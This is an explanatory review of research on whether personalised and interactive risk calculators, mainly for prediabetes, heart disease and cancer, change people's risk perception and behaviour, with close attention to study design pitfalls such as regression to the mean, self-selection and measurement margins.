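# Do interactive risk calculators change what people believe or do?

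## What a risk calculator is and how to tell whether one works

A risk calculator turns a user's own facts or assumptions into an estimate of a risk or future outcome. The most familiar ones are medical. A user enters age, weight, smoking habits and perhaps a cholesterol reading, and the tool returns the chance of a heart attack within ten years, often with advice on lowering it. Other calculators estimate retirement income or the chance that a house will flood. A simulator is a calculator built on a model of a changing system, such as the climate or an investment portfolio. The user can change the model's settings and see the effect over time.

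Health services promote risk calculators on the assumption that people who see their risk more accurately will take steps to reduce it. *Patient reactions to a web-based cardiovascular risk calculator in type 2 diabetes*, a study of patients in primary care, states this assumption explicitly. Researchers have tested it many times, with mixed results that depend heavily on the methods they used.

There are also calculators that take a user's assumptions about artificial intelligence and return a probability that it ends in catastrophe, informally called p(doom). Nobody can check this probability against a record of past AI catastrophes, so the case for these tools has to rest on how they affect users' understanding, beliefs and actions. Most of the evidence on those effects comes from older calculators in other fields.

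### Personalised and interactive tools

A tool is personalised if it computes the estimate from the user's own data, and interactive if the user can change the inputs and see how the estimate changes. Many online calculators are both, so the two features are easy to confuse, but a tool can have one without the other.

| | Not interactive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Not personalised** | A leaflet with the average risk for the whole population | A climate simulator in which the user raises a carbon tax and watches the temperature curve |
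| **Personalised** | A letter with the recipient's own ten-year heart risk | A heart calculator that redraws the user's risk after a click on "stop smoking" |

The word "personalised" also covers much weaker material. In *Does information form matter when giving tailored risk information to patients*, Harris, Noble and Lowers (2017) distinguish a generic message with the patient's name on it, a message aimed at a group such as women over 50, and information based on an assessment of the individual patient. When they searched for studies of the last kind, they rejected 309 papers because the information was not fully personalised. Most of those papers relied on broad characteristics such as age.

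A study that compares a full-featured calculator with a leaflet cannot show which feature made the difference. Harle, Downs and Padman (2012), in *Effectiveness of Personalized and Interactive Health Risk Calculators*, therefore tested the personal estimate and the feedback on changed habits separately. If the personal estimate accounts for the whole effect, designers can leave out the sliders that let users try different habits. The tool may not need to ask for anyone's medical history if the effect comes only from the sliders.

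### From estimate to action

For an estimate to lead to a better outcome, a person has to use the tool, understand the number, believe it, form an intention, act on that intention and keep acting. People drop out at each step, and a study that measures only one step can give a misleading picture of the others.

Some of the people a risk calculator is meant for never get as far as seeing their result. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (Langer, Shaw and Glover, 2026), a guide for employers and insurers who buy such tools, gives an invented example of a diabetes programme with 1,000 eligible patients. The vendor is assigned 960 of them, tries to contact 900, reaches 300 and signs up 200. Of these, 100 complete an assessment and 50 go on to use the programme. The vendor could report an engagement rate of 94% (900 of 960) or 5% (50 of 1,000), depending on which stage it counts as engagement.

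A person can also understand a number without believing it. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which people without cancer received a personal estimate. Immediately afterwards, 87% could repeat their number exactly, though this is a weak test of understanding, since a person can repeat "12%" without knowing that it means 12 people in 100. In one of the trials, researchers asked participants both what number they had received and what they believed their chance to be. The two answers matched only 45% of the time. The person's own figure was higher in 47% of cases and lower in 8%. Risk perception is the chance a person reports believing they have, and it can stay the same even when they remember the calculator's result well.

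Beliefs can change without much change in what people do. In *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention*, Bakhit, Fien and colleagues (2024) pooled trials in which patients learned their risk of heart disease. Patients who were told their risk had 2.3 times the odds of perceiving it accurately, compared with those who were not. For quitting smoking, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, though the margin of error (0.65 to 1.54) is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. There was also no detectable change in exercise, but diet and the use of preventive medication improved in some groups.

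One explanation is that people who accept that the risk is real may still doubt that changing their habits would reduce it, or that they are able to change. Psychologists call the first belief response efficacy and the second self-efficacy. French, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?*, cite an earlier review of general, non-personalised warnings. Later behaviour shifted by 0.23 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread that puts different outcomes on a common scale) when those warnings raised people's sense of risk, and by 0.45 SD when they also raised both kinds of efficacy. French and colleagues then examined nine reviews of personalised risk information and found no strong or lasting effect on behaviour when the information was given alone. Few of the interventions had tried to raise either kind of efficacy.

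The steps do not always come in order. Bonner, Jansen and colleagues (2014) studied patients who used calculators that convert heart risk into a "heart age". The title of their paper, *I Don't Believe It, But I'd Better Do Something About It*, describes people who intended to act without believing the result. A more accurate view of risk can also weaken an intention that a health service wants to encourage. People tend to overestimate their risk of cancer, so an accurate calculator will reassure many of them. In the experiment reported in *Gender Effects on the Impact of Colorectal Cancer Risk Calculators*, the tool lowered users' perceived risk, and its overall effect on the intention to attend screening was positive for men and negative for women.

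Intentions are a poor measure of actions. Langer and colleagues describe a service for joint and muscle pain that asks new patients whether they are considering surgery. The vendor counts a surgery as avoided whenever a patient who answered yes has no operation within a year.

### Risk accuracy and calibration

Many trials report risk accuracy as their main result. Risk accuracy is how close a person's perceived risk is to the calculated risk, so it measures agreement with the calculator. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

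Suppose a calculator gives 1,000 people the same ten-year risk of heart disease, 20%. Ten years later, 100 of them (10%) have developed it. The calculator was badly calibrated for this group, because its estimates implied twice as many cases as occurred. Anna, one of the thousand, had guessed 5% before she used the tool and believed 20% afterwards. Ben, another, had guessed 10% and kept that estimate afterwards. A trial that measured risk accuracy against the calculator's estimate would record Anna as a success and Ben as a failure, even though Ben's figure matched the outcome for the group. Checking calibration requires many predictions and their outcomes, because any one person either develops heart disease or doesn't.

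Bakhit and colleagues warn that a medical risk calculator calibrated on one country's population can overestimate risk in another's. They cite a simulation of 25 heart-risk calculators whose results were not reproducible across time frames and types of patient.

Risk accuracy also depends on how much error the researchers allow. In the trials that Bayne and colleagues reviewed, the definition of "accurate" ranged from matching the calculator's number exactly to being within 10%. Someone with a calculated risk of 12% who answers 15% would be counted as accurate if the limit is five percentage points, but not if it is two. Two trials can therefore report very different shares of accurate users even when the users gave similar answers.

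### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest way to test a risk calculator is to ask people to estimate their risk, have them use the calculator, and then ask again. This design, called a pre/post study, has no comparison group.

*From Misperception to Prevention* (Ehrenberger, Papp-Zipernovszky and colleagues, 2026) reports a Hungarian study in which adults aged 45 to 65 had their heart risk calculated and received written feedback. Some were also offered counselling. Over a year, the share who put themselves in the right risk category (low, medium or high) rose from 39.0% to 50.5%. The feedback may have caused the rise, but participants could also join exercise and diet groups, see their own doctors or read the news during that year. Only 200 of the 376 people recruited had complete enough data for the analysis, and those who came back may have been the more attentive ones. The rise is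 also a net figure, since 50 people moved from a wrong answer to the right one and 27 moved from the right answer to a wrong one after getting the same kind of feedback.

Some of that movement would occur even if nobody had received anything, because of regression to the mean. An unusually high or low answer is often partly due to chance, so the same person's next answer will tend to be closer to their average. This can look like learning. In a hypothetical example, 900 people each have a calculated risk of 20%. None of them has a firm view, and on any given day each is equally likely to answer 10%, 20% or 30%. Researchers ask them twice, a month apart, and show them nothing in between.

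| First answer | People | Average second answer | Correct the first time | Correct the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 300 | 20% | 300 | 100 |
| 30% | 300 | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| All | 900 | 20% | 300 | 300 |

If the researchers had recruited only the 300 people who first answered 30%, the average overestimate would have fallen from ten points to zero and the share of correct answers would have risen from none to a third, even though the full group learned nothing. The people who first answered correctly appear to have got worse, but a study of "people who misjudge their risk" would have left them out.

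In real life people's answers are steadier than this and the effect is smaller, but it is easy to find. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, followed 967 students in New Zealand who filled in a standard questionnaire on problem drinking twice, six months apart, and received no treatment. The average score of the whole group rose by about one point. Among students who had scored 20 or more the first time, it fell by two. Had a counselling service enrolled only those heavy drinkers, it would have had a success to report. (The calculation assumes that nothing else during the year affected heavy and light drinkers differently.)

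A finding that the people furthest from the truth improved the most doesn't show that a calculator works. A useful calculator would produce that pattern, but the pattern would also appear if people hadn't used one.

### Users who select themselves

Studies of people who already use a calculator can also mislead, because those people chose to use it. *Personalized risk communication for personalized risk assessment* reports a two-month survey on the website of a Canadian life expectancy calculator. Eighty percent of respondents found at least one of the calculator's measures highly motivating. But only 317 of the 9,823 people who used the calculator in that period completed the survey, and they had healthier habits than the rest. The survey also had no comparison group and did not check whether anyone later changed anything, so it is evidence only that some interested people liked the tool.

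Workplace wellness programmes in the United States show why comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem. These programmes usually include a health risk assessment, along with classes and advice. Older studies compared employees who joined with those who did not, and found large benefits. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* (2019), a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised evaluations, compares those studies with two in which chance decided who could take part, and in these most of the apparent benefit disappeared. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports that participants in one of the two programmes had lower medical spending and healthier habits than non-participants in the year before it began.

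### Randomised trials and active controls

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the tool or to a comparison group. With enough participants, both groups contain similar numbers of extreme answers, health enthusiasts and people who have just read an alarming article, so the tool probably caused any difference between the groups at the end. The comparison group matters because people in it often change too. McCambridge and colleagues note that in trials of brief advice on alcohol, the untreated groups typically report cutting their drinking by about 20%, which is more than the extra reduction in the groups that get the advice.

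Random assignment protects against self-selection only if researchers compare everyone they assigned. If half the people offered a calculator never open it, and the researchers drop them from the analysis, self-selection returns. If the researchers keep them, a tool that raises some behaviour by ten percentage points among its users will show a gain of only five. The smaller figure is the effect of offering the tool, which is usually what a health service or an employer needs to know.

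A trial that compares a risk calculator with nothing can show whether the whole package works, but not which part of it is responsible. The tool group received a personal number, but they also received general information and spent ten minutes thinking about their health. To isolate one feature, researchers use an active control, which is a comparison group that gets a similar tool or text without that feature. *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour* (Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that tested personalisation by giving all patients the same interactive guide to bowel cancer screening and showing only one group their personal risk. Bayne and colleagues describe another trial, which tested interactivity by giving people their personal risk of bowel cancer and letting only some of them alter their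 risk factors on screen.

Effects tend to look smaller against an active control because the comparison group also gets some help. In the heart trials that Bakhit and colleagues pooled, the odds of a reported improvement in diet were 1.76 times as high with risk information as with usual care. Against active controls the ratio was 1.35, with a margin of error that included no effect. The two ratios come from different trials, and only a handful of them, so the gap is suggestive at most. A null result against an active control means that the one feature being tested added nothing the trial could detect, and the tool as a whole may still be useful.

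### Answers that please the researcher and recorded behaviour

Randomisation does not prevent bias from participants who guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Someone who has just used a calculator about the dangers of inactivity can guess the desired answer to "Do you intend to exercise more?", while the comparison group gets no such hint. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, a guide to studies that give people facts and measure the response, conclude that this effect is probably small in many online surveys but can matter on sensitive subjects. They also warn about anchoring, in which a number people have just seen shifts their next numerical answer towards it, whether or not they believe it. A user who sees 14% on the screen and types 14% a minute later may have changed their mind or may only be repeating the figure.

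Anchoring tends to weaken over time, so Haaland and colleagues recommend asking again in a later survey. Some researchers also disguise the later survey as an unrelated study, with a different layout and consent form, so participants have no reason to connect it with the tool.

The strongest check on both problems is a field experiment, which randomly assigns the tool to people in their ordinary lives and measures the outcome from records such as insurance claims, clinic attendance or account balances. People may not know they are in a study, and few would change their savings to please a researcher. The two wellness trials show how far self-reports and records can diverge. In one, at a chain of warehouse stores, workers offered the programme reported more regular exercise and more effort to manage their weight, but after 18 months the researchers found no improvement in health, medical spending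 or job performance. The workers may have been telling the truth, since extra exercise can take longer than that to affect medical spending. A claims database also doesn't show whether anyone understood or believed their risk, so a researcher who wants to know where a calculator failed has to ask its users as well.

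## Prediabetes calculators and the separate effect of interactivity

People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is above normal but not high enough for a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. Many don't know they have it. A blood test can confirm or rule out prediabetes, so a calculator that persuaded high-risk users to get tested would be useful even if it changed nothing else.

Harle and colleagues tested such a calculator on university employees, as part of the human resources office's health promotion work. They randomly assigned each employee to one of three websites. The first gave general information about the risk of prediabetes, the second calculated the employee's own risk, and the third calculated it and also showed how it would change with healthier habits. This design let the researchers test the two features separately.

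Employees who saw their own estimate did not, in general, perceive their risk more accurately than those who read the general site, and the interactive feedback did not improve accuracy either. Neither feature increased healthy behaviour, which the researchers measured by asking about interest in follow-up preventive services. Such interest is closer to an intention than to an action, so the trial does not show whether anyone went for a test.

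An earlier, smaller trial produced similar results. Harle, Padman and Downs (2008), in *The impact of web-based diabetes risk calculators on information processing*, randomly assigned 100 middle-aged and elderly adults to three versions of a diabetes calculator. Personalisation and interactivity did not make users pay more attention or think about the information more carefully. They found modest evidence that the personal estimate made users' beliefs about their risk more accurate. With only about 33 people per version, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

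To find out why the features did so little, Harle, Downs and Padman (*Designing a Personalized Health Risk Communication Website to Motivate User Attention*, 2008) asked six women to think aloud while using the calculator. All six entered details such as their age, weight, blood pressure, exercise and family history. Three then saw their own chance of having prediabetes, and could adjust the values for weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or activity to see how it changed. The other three saw only the average person's risk. Both versions had eight links to further information. The women who saw a personal estimate opened three, three and none of the links, while the others opened eight, seven and two.

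The comments of the women without a personal estimate suggest a reason. They had typed in their details, so they expected personal feedback and looked for it in the links. One thought the site was going to "yell at her" about her weight. The women who saw their own number may have felt that they already had the information they wanted. Six people are too few to establish this, but their comments point to a flaw in the comparison. A general website that first asks for a user's blood pressure creates an expectation of personal feedback that a leaflet would not, and this could have made the comparison group unusually attentive.

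If users stop reading once they have their number, a doctor may be better placed to help them use it. *Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits* describes an American health care organisation that gave doctors a calculator for patients with prediabetes. Within three years, 19.5% of patients whose care team had the estimates developed diabetes, compared with 27.6% of similar patients who received usual care. The researchers matched the two groups on known characteristics instead of assigning patients at random, so other differences between the patients or their doctors could explain the gap. The share of doctors and other providers who felt confident estimating a patient's risk rose from 41.6% to 92.8%, while the share among patients rose only from 63.8% to 66.9%. If the calculator did prevent diabetes, it probably did so more through doctors' decisions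 than through patients' beliefs.

### Good news and bad news

The overall averages in the 2012 trial combine two groups that responded differently. Employees who had overestimated their risk lowered their estimate by 16%, while those who had underestimated it raised theirs by only 2%. (It is unclear from Harle and colleagues' abstract whether these are percentage points, so a 16% fall from an estimate of 50% could mean a new estimate of 34% or 42%.) The smaller change was therefore among people who underestimated their risk, the group a health service most wants to reach.

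The study randomized which website each employee saw, but not whether their initial risk estimate was too high or too low, so the asymmetry could have several causes.

In motivated disbelief, people reject a result because it is unwelcome. In *Patient reactions to a web-based cardiovascular risk calculator in type 2 diabetes*, patients who found their result upsetting often discounted it. The review *Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication* describes a trial of 174 young adults with an average age of 19. Those who smoked or ate almost no fruit received a high-risk result, shown as either a 69% lifetime risk or an equivalent "age". They found their results less credible than low-risk participants found theirs. But a 19-year-old might doubt a 69% risk because it seems implausible rather than because it is unwelcome.

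Laboratory studies of the same question have had mixed results. *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply to Shah and colleagues, cites numerous experiments in which good news changed beliefs more than bad news. Shah and colleagues had argued that such a bias is unlikely except in special cases, such as sports fans and smokers. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, with only 27 participants, compared people's revisions with those recommended by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Bad news should have moved people more than good news, but it moved them less. The first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, with 109 participants, found no significant difference. About 43% gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad news.

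The asymmetry could also arise without any bias, because people who overestimate a low risk can have a larger error to correct. If the calculated risk is 15%, a guess can be up to 85 percentage points too high but at most 15 too low. Suppose Carla and David both have a calculated risk of 15%. Carla guessed 47% and David guessed 11%, and after using the calculator each closes half the gap between their guess and the result. Carla's estimate falls by 16 points, to 31%, and David's rises by two, to 13%. These changes match those the trial reported (if its figures are percentage points), even though Carla and David were equally willing to accept the result.

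It therefore matters whether researchers measure how far people's beliefs moved or what share of the gap they closed. Silarova, Douglas and colleagues (2018), in *Risk accuracy of type 2 diabetes in middle aged adults*, followed 379 people in England who received an estimate of their lifetime risk of diabetes by post. The table shows the median difference between the risk people believed they had and the risk the researchers had calculated.

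| | Before the estimate | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who first underestimated | 10 points too low | 0 | 1 point too low |
| People who first overestimated | 26 points too high | 11 points too high | 19 points too high |

The median for overestimators moved further at first, by 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for underestimators. But the median error among underestimators fell to zero and stayed close to it, while the median error among overestimators shrank by a little over half and then grew back much of the way. On this measure the bad news had the more lasting effect, the opposite of the pattern among the university employees.

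The median of zero makes the underestimators look more accurate than they were. Immediately after reading their result, 24% of them gave the exact figure, 43% were still too low and 33% were too high. Everyone in this analysis had received an estimate, so regression to the mean may also explain some of the improvement in both groups. It could have contributed to the 2012 result too, especially if the overestimators' first answers were the more extreme.

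However, room to move on the scale probably doesn't fully explain the prediabetes results. *A Clustering Approach to Segmenting Users of Internet-based Risk Calculators* (2018) grouped users of a prediabetes website by their calculated risk and their initial beliefs. High-risk people who had underestimated their risk had plenty of room to raise their estimates, but their accuracy improved much less than that of high-risk people who had overestimated. This is some evidence for motivated disbelief. It may not be independent evidence, because the data come from a field experiment that closely resembles the 2012 trial and could be the same one.

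### Interactive graphics and worse choices

Besides letting users try out different habits, a calculator can be made interactive by having them draw the risk themselves. Some designers do this on the theory that people think harder about a number when they have to do something with it. *Cool but Counterproductive* (Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman, 2011) tested this idea in an online experiment with 3,354 American adults.

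Participants imagined that they had thyroid cancer and had to choose between two equally effective radiation treatments. In one version of the scenario, the first treatment caused fatigue in 12% of patients and mouth or throat problems in 21%. The second caused fatigue in 11% and mouth or throat problems in 15%, so it was the correct choice.

Half the participants saw each risk as a number and a grid of 100 blocks, with that many already coloured in. The other half saw the same number beside a blank grid and had to click or drag to colour in the blocks themselves. The last two rows of the table cover only participants who saw the version with a clearly better treatment.

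| | Completed grids | Grids to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Quit on the pages with the grids | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Median time on those pages | 52 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Finished the survey | 79.3% | 65.5% |
| Chose the better treatment, among those who answered | 73.8% | 61.6% |
| Chose the better treatment, among everyone assigned | 64.0% | 41.9% |

The final row counts people who quit as not having chosen the better treatment, so it combines the effects of annoyance and confusion. The row above it excludes them, which reintroduces self-selection. But if the least patient participants quit, those who remained in the interactive group should have had an advantage, and they still did worse. When the treatments were more evenly matched, the type of graphic made no clear difference to people's choices.

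Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that people may have focused on working out how to use the grid, which left less attention for what the numbers meant. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Only 64% of those who answered had filled in all four grids correctly, so some people did struggle with the task. But even those who filled in every grid correctly chose the better treatment only 67.5% of the time, no better than people who had just looked at a picture. The researchers had not put the interface through outside usability testing, and healthy volunteers in an imaginary scenario have less reason to persevere than patients do.

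Other interactive tasks have had better results. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of decision aids, describes an experiment in which participants who drew a bar graph judged the risk of side effects more accurately than those who only looked at one. In another experiment, people clicked squares in a grid until they uncovered a case of the disease, and this narrowed the difference in risk perception between people with high and low numeracy. The guide calls the research sparse and cites no published study that tested such tasks in a working decision aid.

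None of these tasks let users change an input and watch the estimate change, so they do not show that sliders are harmful. But they do suggest that interactivity has drawbacks, since any control that users have to learn will take time and some users will give up. The most direct way to find out whether sliders are worth these drawbacks is to show the comparison group still images of the same results, as researchers did when they tested the climate simulator En-ROADS against screenshots.

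### Decimal places and false precision

Many risk calculators show more digits than their models can justify. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 55-year-old woman who uses two websites to find her ten-year risk of breast cancer. One gives 2.1% and the other 5.05399%. The second figure appears exact to a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, but the two results differ by almost three percentage points.

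To test how decimal places affect users, the researchers asked 3,422 American adults to imagine visiting a kidney cancer calculator. The participants answered real questions about risk factors, but the result was always close to 2%, shown with a randomly chosen number of decimal places. About ten minutes later, after an unrelated survey, they were asked without warning to recall the number. The researchers counted an answer as approximately correct if it was within 50% of the original, or roughly between 1% and 3%.

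| Decimal places | Rated the estimate highly believable | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it approximately | Odds ratio for approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 93% | 96% | (baseline) |
| One | 45% | 83% | 94% | 0.65 |
| Two | 45% | 70% | 95% | 0.70 |
| Three | 42% | 43% | 94% | 0.61 |

The odds ratios make the differences in approximate recall look larger than they are. When 96% of people remember a number, 24 remember it for each one who doesn't. At 94%, about 16 do, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.65. The difference is statistically reliable but is only about two people in a hundred. For exact recall the odds ratios are 0.36, 0.17 and 0.06, largely because 2.133 is harder to memorise than 2.

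Decimals also had only a small effect on belief. When participants compared two estimates side by side, most (80%) found them equally believable, and the rest leaned slightly towards the one with fewer decimals. A minority described the one with more decimals as more scientific. Estimates with decimals tended to feel larger, even though half the participants who saw decimals had a figure just below 2%.

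False precision therefore has drawbacks but no benefit for users, at least for hypothetical risks of about this size. Witteman and colleagues recommend rounding to whole numbers, with one decimal place where users need it to see a difference. Interactive calculators will often need the decimal place. If a user with a risk of 2.4% clicks on "lose weight" and the estimate falls to 1.6%, the risk has dropped by a third, but a calculator that rounds to whole numbers will show 2% both times.

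## Cancer risk calculators

People tend to estimate their cancer risk as much higher than the figure a calculator gives them. *A randomised controlled trial of the effect of providing online risk information* (Masson, Mills and colleagues, 2020) asked British adults to estimate their chance of developing one of five common preventable cancers within ten years. Their median estimate was 25%, while the median calculated risk was 0.83%. A cancer calculator therefore has to show most users that their risk is low while still giving them a reason to stop smoking or attend screening.

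### Three ways to display the same risk

Masson and colleagues recruited 1,018 people aged 30 to 74 through an online panel and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone received advice on smoking, weight, alcohol, exercise, fruit and vegetables, and red and processed meat. One group received only the advice. The other three also saw their calculated risk, shown as a bar chart, a pictograph (a grid of icons, usually 1,000 with one section magnified) or a scale without numbers. People in these groups could set targets, such as drinking less, and see how their risk would change.

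A belief counted as accurate if it was within five percentage points of the calculated risk. The table shows the share of people with accurate beliefs at the start and the percentage-point change in that share.

| | Accurate at the start | Change straight after | Change straight after, high numeracy | Change straight after, low numeracy | Change after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 19% | −3.0 | −2.8 | −3.6 | −6.4 |
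| Bar chart | 21% | +6.5 | +9.7 | −1.9 | −10.5 |
| Pictograph | 19% | +30.1 | +36.0 | +10.4 | −1.8 |
| Scale without numbers | 18% | −2.4 | −3.1 | 0 | −4.5 |

Immediately after using the tool, almost half the pictograph group had an accurate belief, compared with about a quarter of the bar chart group. Three months later, every group was slightly less accurate than at the start. The only remaining difference was that the pictograph group was better than the group with the wordless scale at judging whether their risk was above or below average for their age and sex. But the pictograph group had improved by only 0.5 points since the start, while the other group had got worse by 10.4.

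Some participants may not have been thinking in percentages. At the start, 18% of all participants put their risk at exactly 50%, and 16% did so immediately after receiving the trial's materials. Masson and colleagues suggest that "50%" may be a way of saying "I don't know".

### Numeracy

The improvement in accuracy came mainly from people with high numeracy, who made up about three-quarters of the sample. Masson and colleagues detected no effect among the rest. Low-numeracy users who saw a pictograph improved by ten points, but there were only 57 of them, too few to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

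Bayne and colleagues describe a similar result from a trial with 2,918 American women. Among women whose ten-year risk of breast cancer was below 1.5%, those with high numeracy corrected their overestimates more than those with low numeracy. Above 1.5%, numeracy made no detectable difference, so very small percentages may be the main difficulty. The tool consistently improved answers that women gave as percentages, but not answers they gave as a number out of 1,000.

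Interactive displays that let users experience a probability as well as read it might help. *Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* reports on RealRisks, a decision aid with such displays. After using it, a group of largely Hispanic women in Upper Manhattan, including those with low numeracy, had more accurate beliefs. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and women with low numeracy tend to overestimate their risk of breast cancer, so regression to the mean could explain some of the change.

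### A five-point margin on a risk below 1%

For someone with a calculated risk of 0.83%, the five-point rule counts any answer from 0% to 5.83% as accurate. An answer of 5% passes, even though it is six times the calculated risk. For someone with a calculated risk of 20%, an answer of 26% fails, even though it is too high by less than a third.

The rule also makes it almost impossible to be counted as underestimating. Nobody with a risk below 5% can guess more than five points too low, and the researchers recorded only two underestimators at the start. They repeated the analysis with margins of one point and ten points and report that it made no difference. Even with the one-point margin, an answer of 1.8% from the typical participant would count as accurate, though it is more than double the calculated risk. A proportional margin, such as half to twice the calculated figure, would treat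 small and large risks more evenly.

A person can also pass the five-point test without noticing what the targets were meant to show. The typical participant's risk was about 1.2 times that of someone of the same age and sex with the recommended lifestyle. Following all the advice would therefore lower a risk of 0.83% to roughly 0.7%, or about one fewer case per 700 people.

The trial found no sign that users who noticed how small the reduction was decided it was not worth the effort. People who saw their risk believed slightly more strongly than the advice-only group that the recommended changes would work.

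### Lifestyle three months later

The trial's main outcome was each person's risk divided by the risk of someone of the same age and sex with the recommended lifestyle. The researchers calculated this ratio from the habits people reported at the start and again after three months. They found no difference between the groups (p = 0.71). The average ratio started at about 1.5, then fell by 0.07 in the bar chart group and hardly changed in the others.

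Straight after seeing their risk, people had slightly stronger intentions than the advice-only group to eat more fruit and vegetables and less processed meat, but neither change in diet followed. Masson and colleagues note that earlier reviews, including one of cancer risk tools in primary care, had found the same gap between intention and behaviour.

Sixty percent of participants opened none of the six pages of advice, and the typical person in the advice-only group spent only 46 seconds on them. Even among those who had opened at least one page, the researchers found no difference in intentions or behaviour.

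The trial was better suited to detecting a large effect than a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 0.3 in the ratio, which is more than half of the average participant's excess risk. Half of the participants started at a ratio of about 1.2 or below, so many had little room to improve.

Everyone who saw a risk could also set targets, so the trial does not show whether the targets helped. The bowel cancer trial in Bayne and colleagues' review did test this feature separately, with 353 primary care patients. Those who could alter their risk factors in the calculator became more accurate about their risk than those who could not. This is a better result for interactivity than in the prediabetes trials, but the researchers measured accuracy only immediately afterwards.

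### Why people reject their number

In a breast cancer trial that Bayne and colleagues reviewed, 102 people correctly recalled the risk estimate they had received. When the researchers asked them what they believed their risk was, fewer than one in five gave a figure within half a percentage point of that estimate. Most (71%) gave a higher figure.

Fewer people disagree with their estimate when asked directly. In another of the trials, 53% of women said their actual risk was "just the same" as the estimate, while 38% thought it was greater. *Belief in numbers* (2013), a study led by Laura Scherer, tested an online programme about drugs that reduce the risk of breast cancer. Nearly 20% of its 690 participants said they did not believe their risk estimate.

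The different rates partly reflect how strictly researchers define acceptance. A woman who expects a risk of 25%, is told it is 3% and then believes it is 10% would fail a half-point test, even though she has moved about two-thirds of the way. Bayne and colleagues think this is common, and that people combine the new figure with what they already believed. They describe a small study of female students whose calculated risk of breast cancer was about 11%. One group first put their risk at 48% on average and lowered it to 27% after receiving the estimate. A second group also read about two other women with worse risk factors, and their average fell from 45% to 17%.

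In Scherer's study, the most common reason women gave for disbelieving their risk estimate was that it did not fully account for their personal and family history. A third of women cited a gut instinct that the number was too high or too low, according to The ASCO Post, a cancer news publication. Telling half the participants how the programme calculated their risk made them more likely to believe that the estimate was personalised, but it did not get rid of the disbelief.

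Researchers can also mistake disbelief for forgetting when women misreport their calculated risk. The ASCO Post reports that 22% of the women who misreported their number said they disagreed with it. Scherer told Glasgow (2023), in *To Trust or Not to Trust Your Breast Cancer Risk Calculation*, that some had deliberately written down a different number because they felt the original was not theirs.

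Some of these objections are reasonable. Masson and colleagues' own model was well calibrated but poor at distinguishing women who later developed one of the cancers from women who did not. In a pair with one of each, the woman who developed cancer would have the higher predicted risk only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

More information can also change an estimate considerably, so a patient who objects that a calculator left something out can be right. López-Fernández, Duran-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized study of 2 risk assessment models*, recalculated the risk of 663 Spanish women with a family history of breast cancer. Adding breast density and a genetic score to the usual questions moved a third of the women to a different risk group.

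Other women don't object to the calculation but don't think the result describes them. *How do women at increased risk of breast cancer make sense* reports interviews with women whose estimates were above average. Three trusted the people who had calculated their risk and had no reason to doubt the estimate, yet did not think of themselves as at increased risk. One, who had a healthy lifestyle and no family history of the disease, still considered her risk below average.

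Family history can also have the opposite effect, making a low risk estimate hard to accept. Fennell, Abukar and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of implementation of personalised risk estimates for breast cancer*, reviewed interview and survey studies from clinics. One woman who had lost relatives to cancer thought she should probably accept her low calculated risk, but couldn't. Motivated disbelief, which may have affected the prediabetes users, doesn't easily explain her reaction, because her result was good news.

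Fennell and colleagues also found that women were more likely to believe a result if they trusted the professional who gave it. One woman began to doubt her very high estimate when her doctor couldn't explain it. *Are women's breast cancer risk appraisals in line with updated clinical risk* describes a British family history clinic where patients' beliefs about their risk did follow their estimates. The researchers suggest that years of good care had led the women to trust the service. People who use an online calculator don't have that history of care as a reason to trust it.

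This evidence about trust comes from interviews and from clinics without a comparison group, so it cannot show that trust was the cause. López-Fernández and colleagues randomised women at average or moderate risk to receive their results either in person or in a four-minute recorded video. The two groups were equally worried about cancer afterwards, though the women who met a professional were more satisfied. Across the whole study, the share of women who placed themselves in the right risk group rose from 47% to 65%, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and only 47% of participants completed the second questionnaire.

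Scherer has since begun a larger study of why women reject their estimates. A woman may find the number threatening, it may conflict with what she has heard before, or she may doubt that the researchers who built the calculator studied people like her. Scherer expects this doubt to matter especially to Black women, whom medical research has often left out.

### Pooled results on accuracy and worry

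Bayne and colleagues could combine only three trials on how accurately people judged their own percentage risk, all about bowel cancer. People who received a risk estimate were more likely to be accurate immediately afterwards than those who did not, but the paper gives two figures for how much more likely. The figure is 4.16 times in the abstract (margin of error 1.28 to 13.49) and 2.59 times in the main text (1.40 to 4.81), and both margins are wide. Only 44% of people who received an estimate were accurate.

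Few trials checked whether the improvement lasted. In one that followed 752 women for two years, a printed booklet with a personal breast cancer estimate had no effect on accuracy when given alone. Women who received the booklet and telephone counselling had about twice the comparison group's odds of being accurate.

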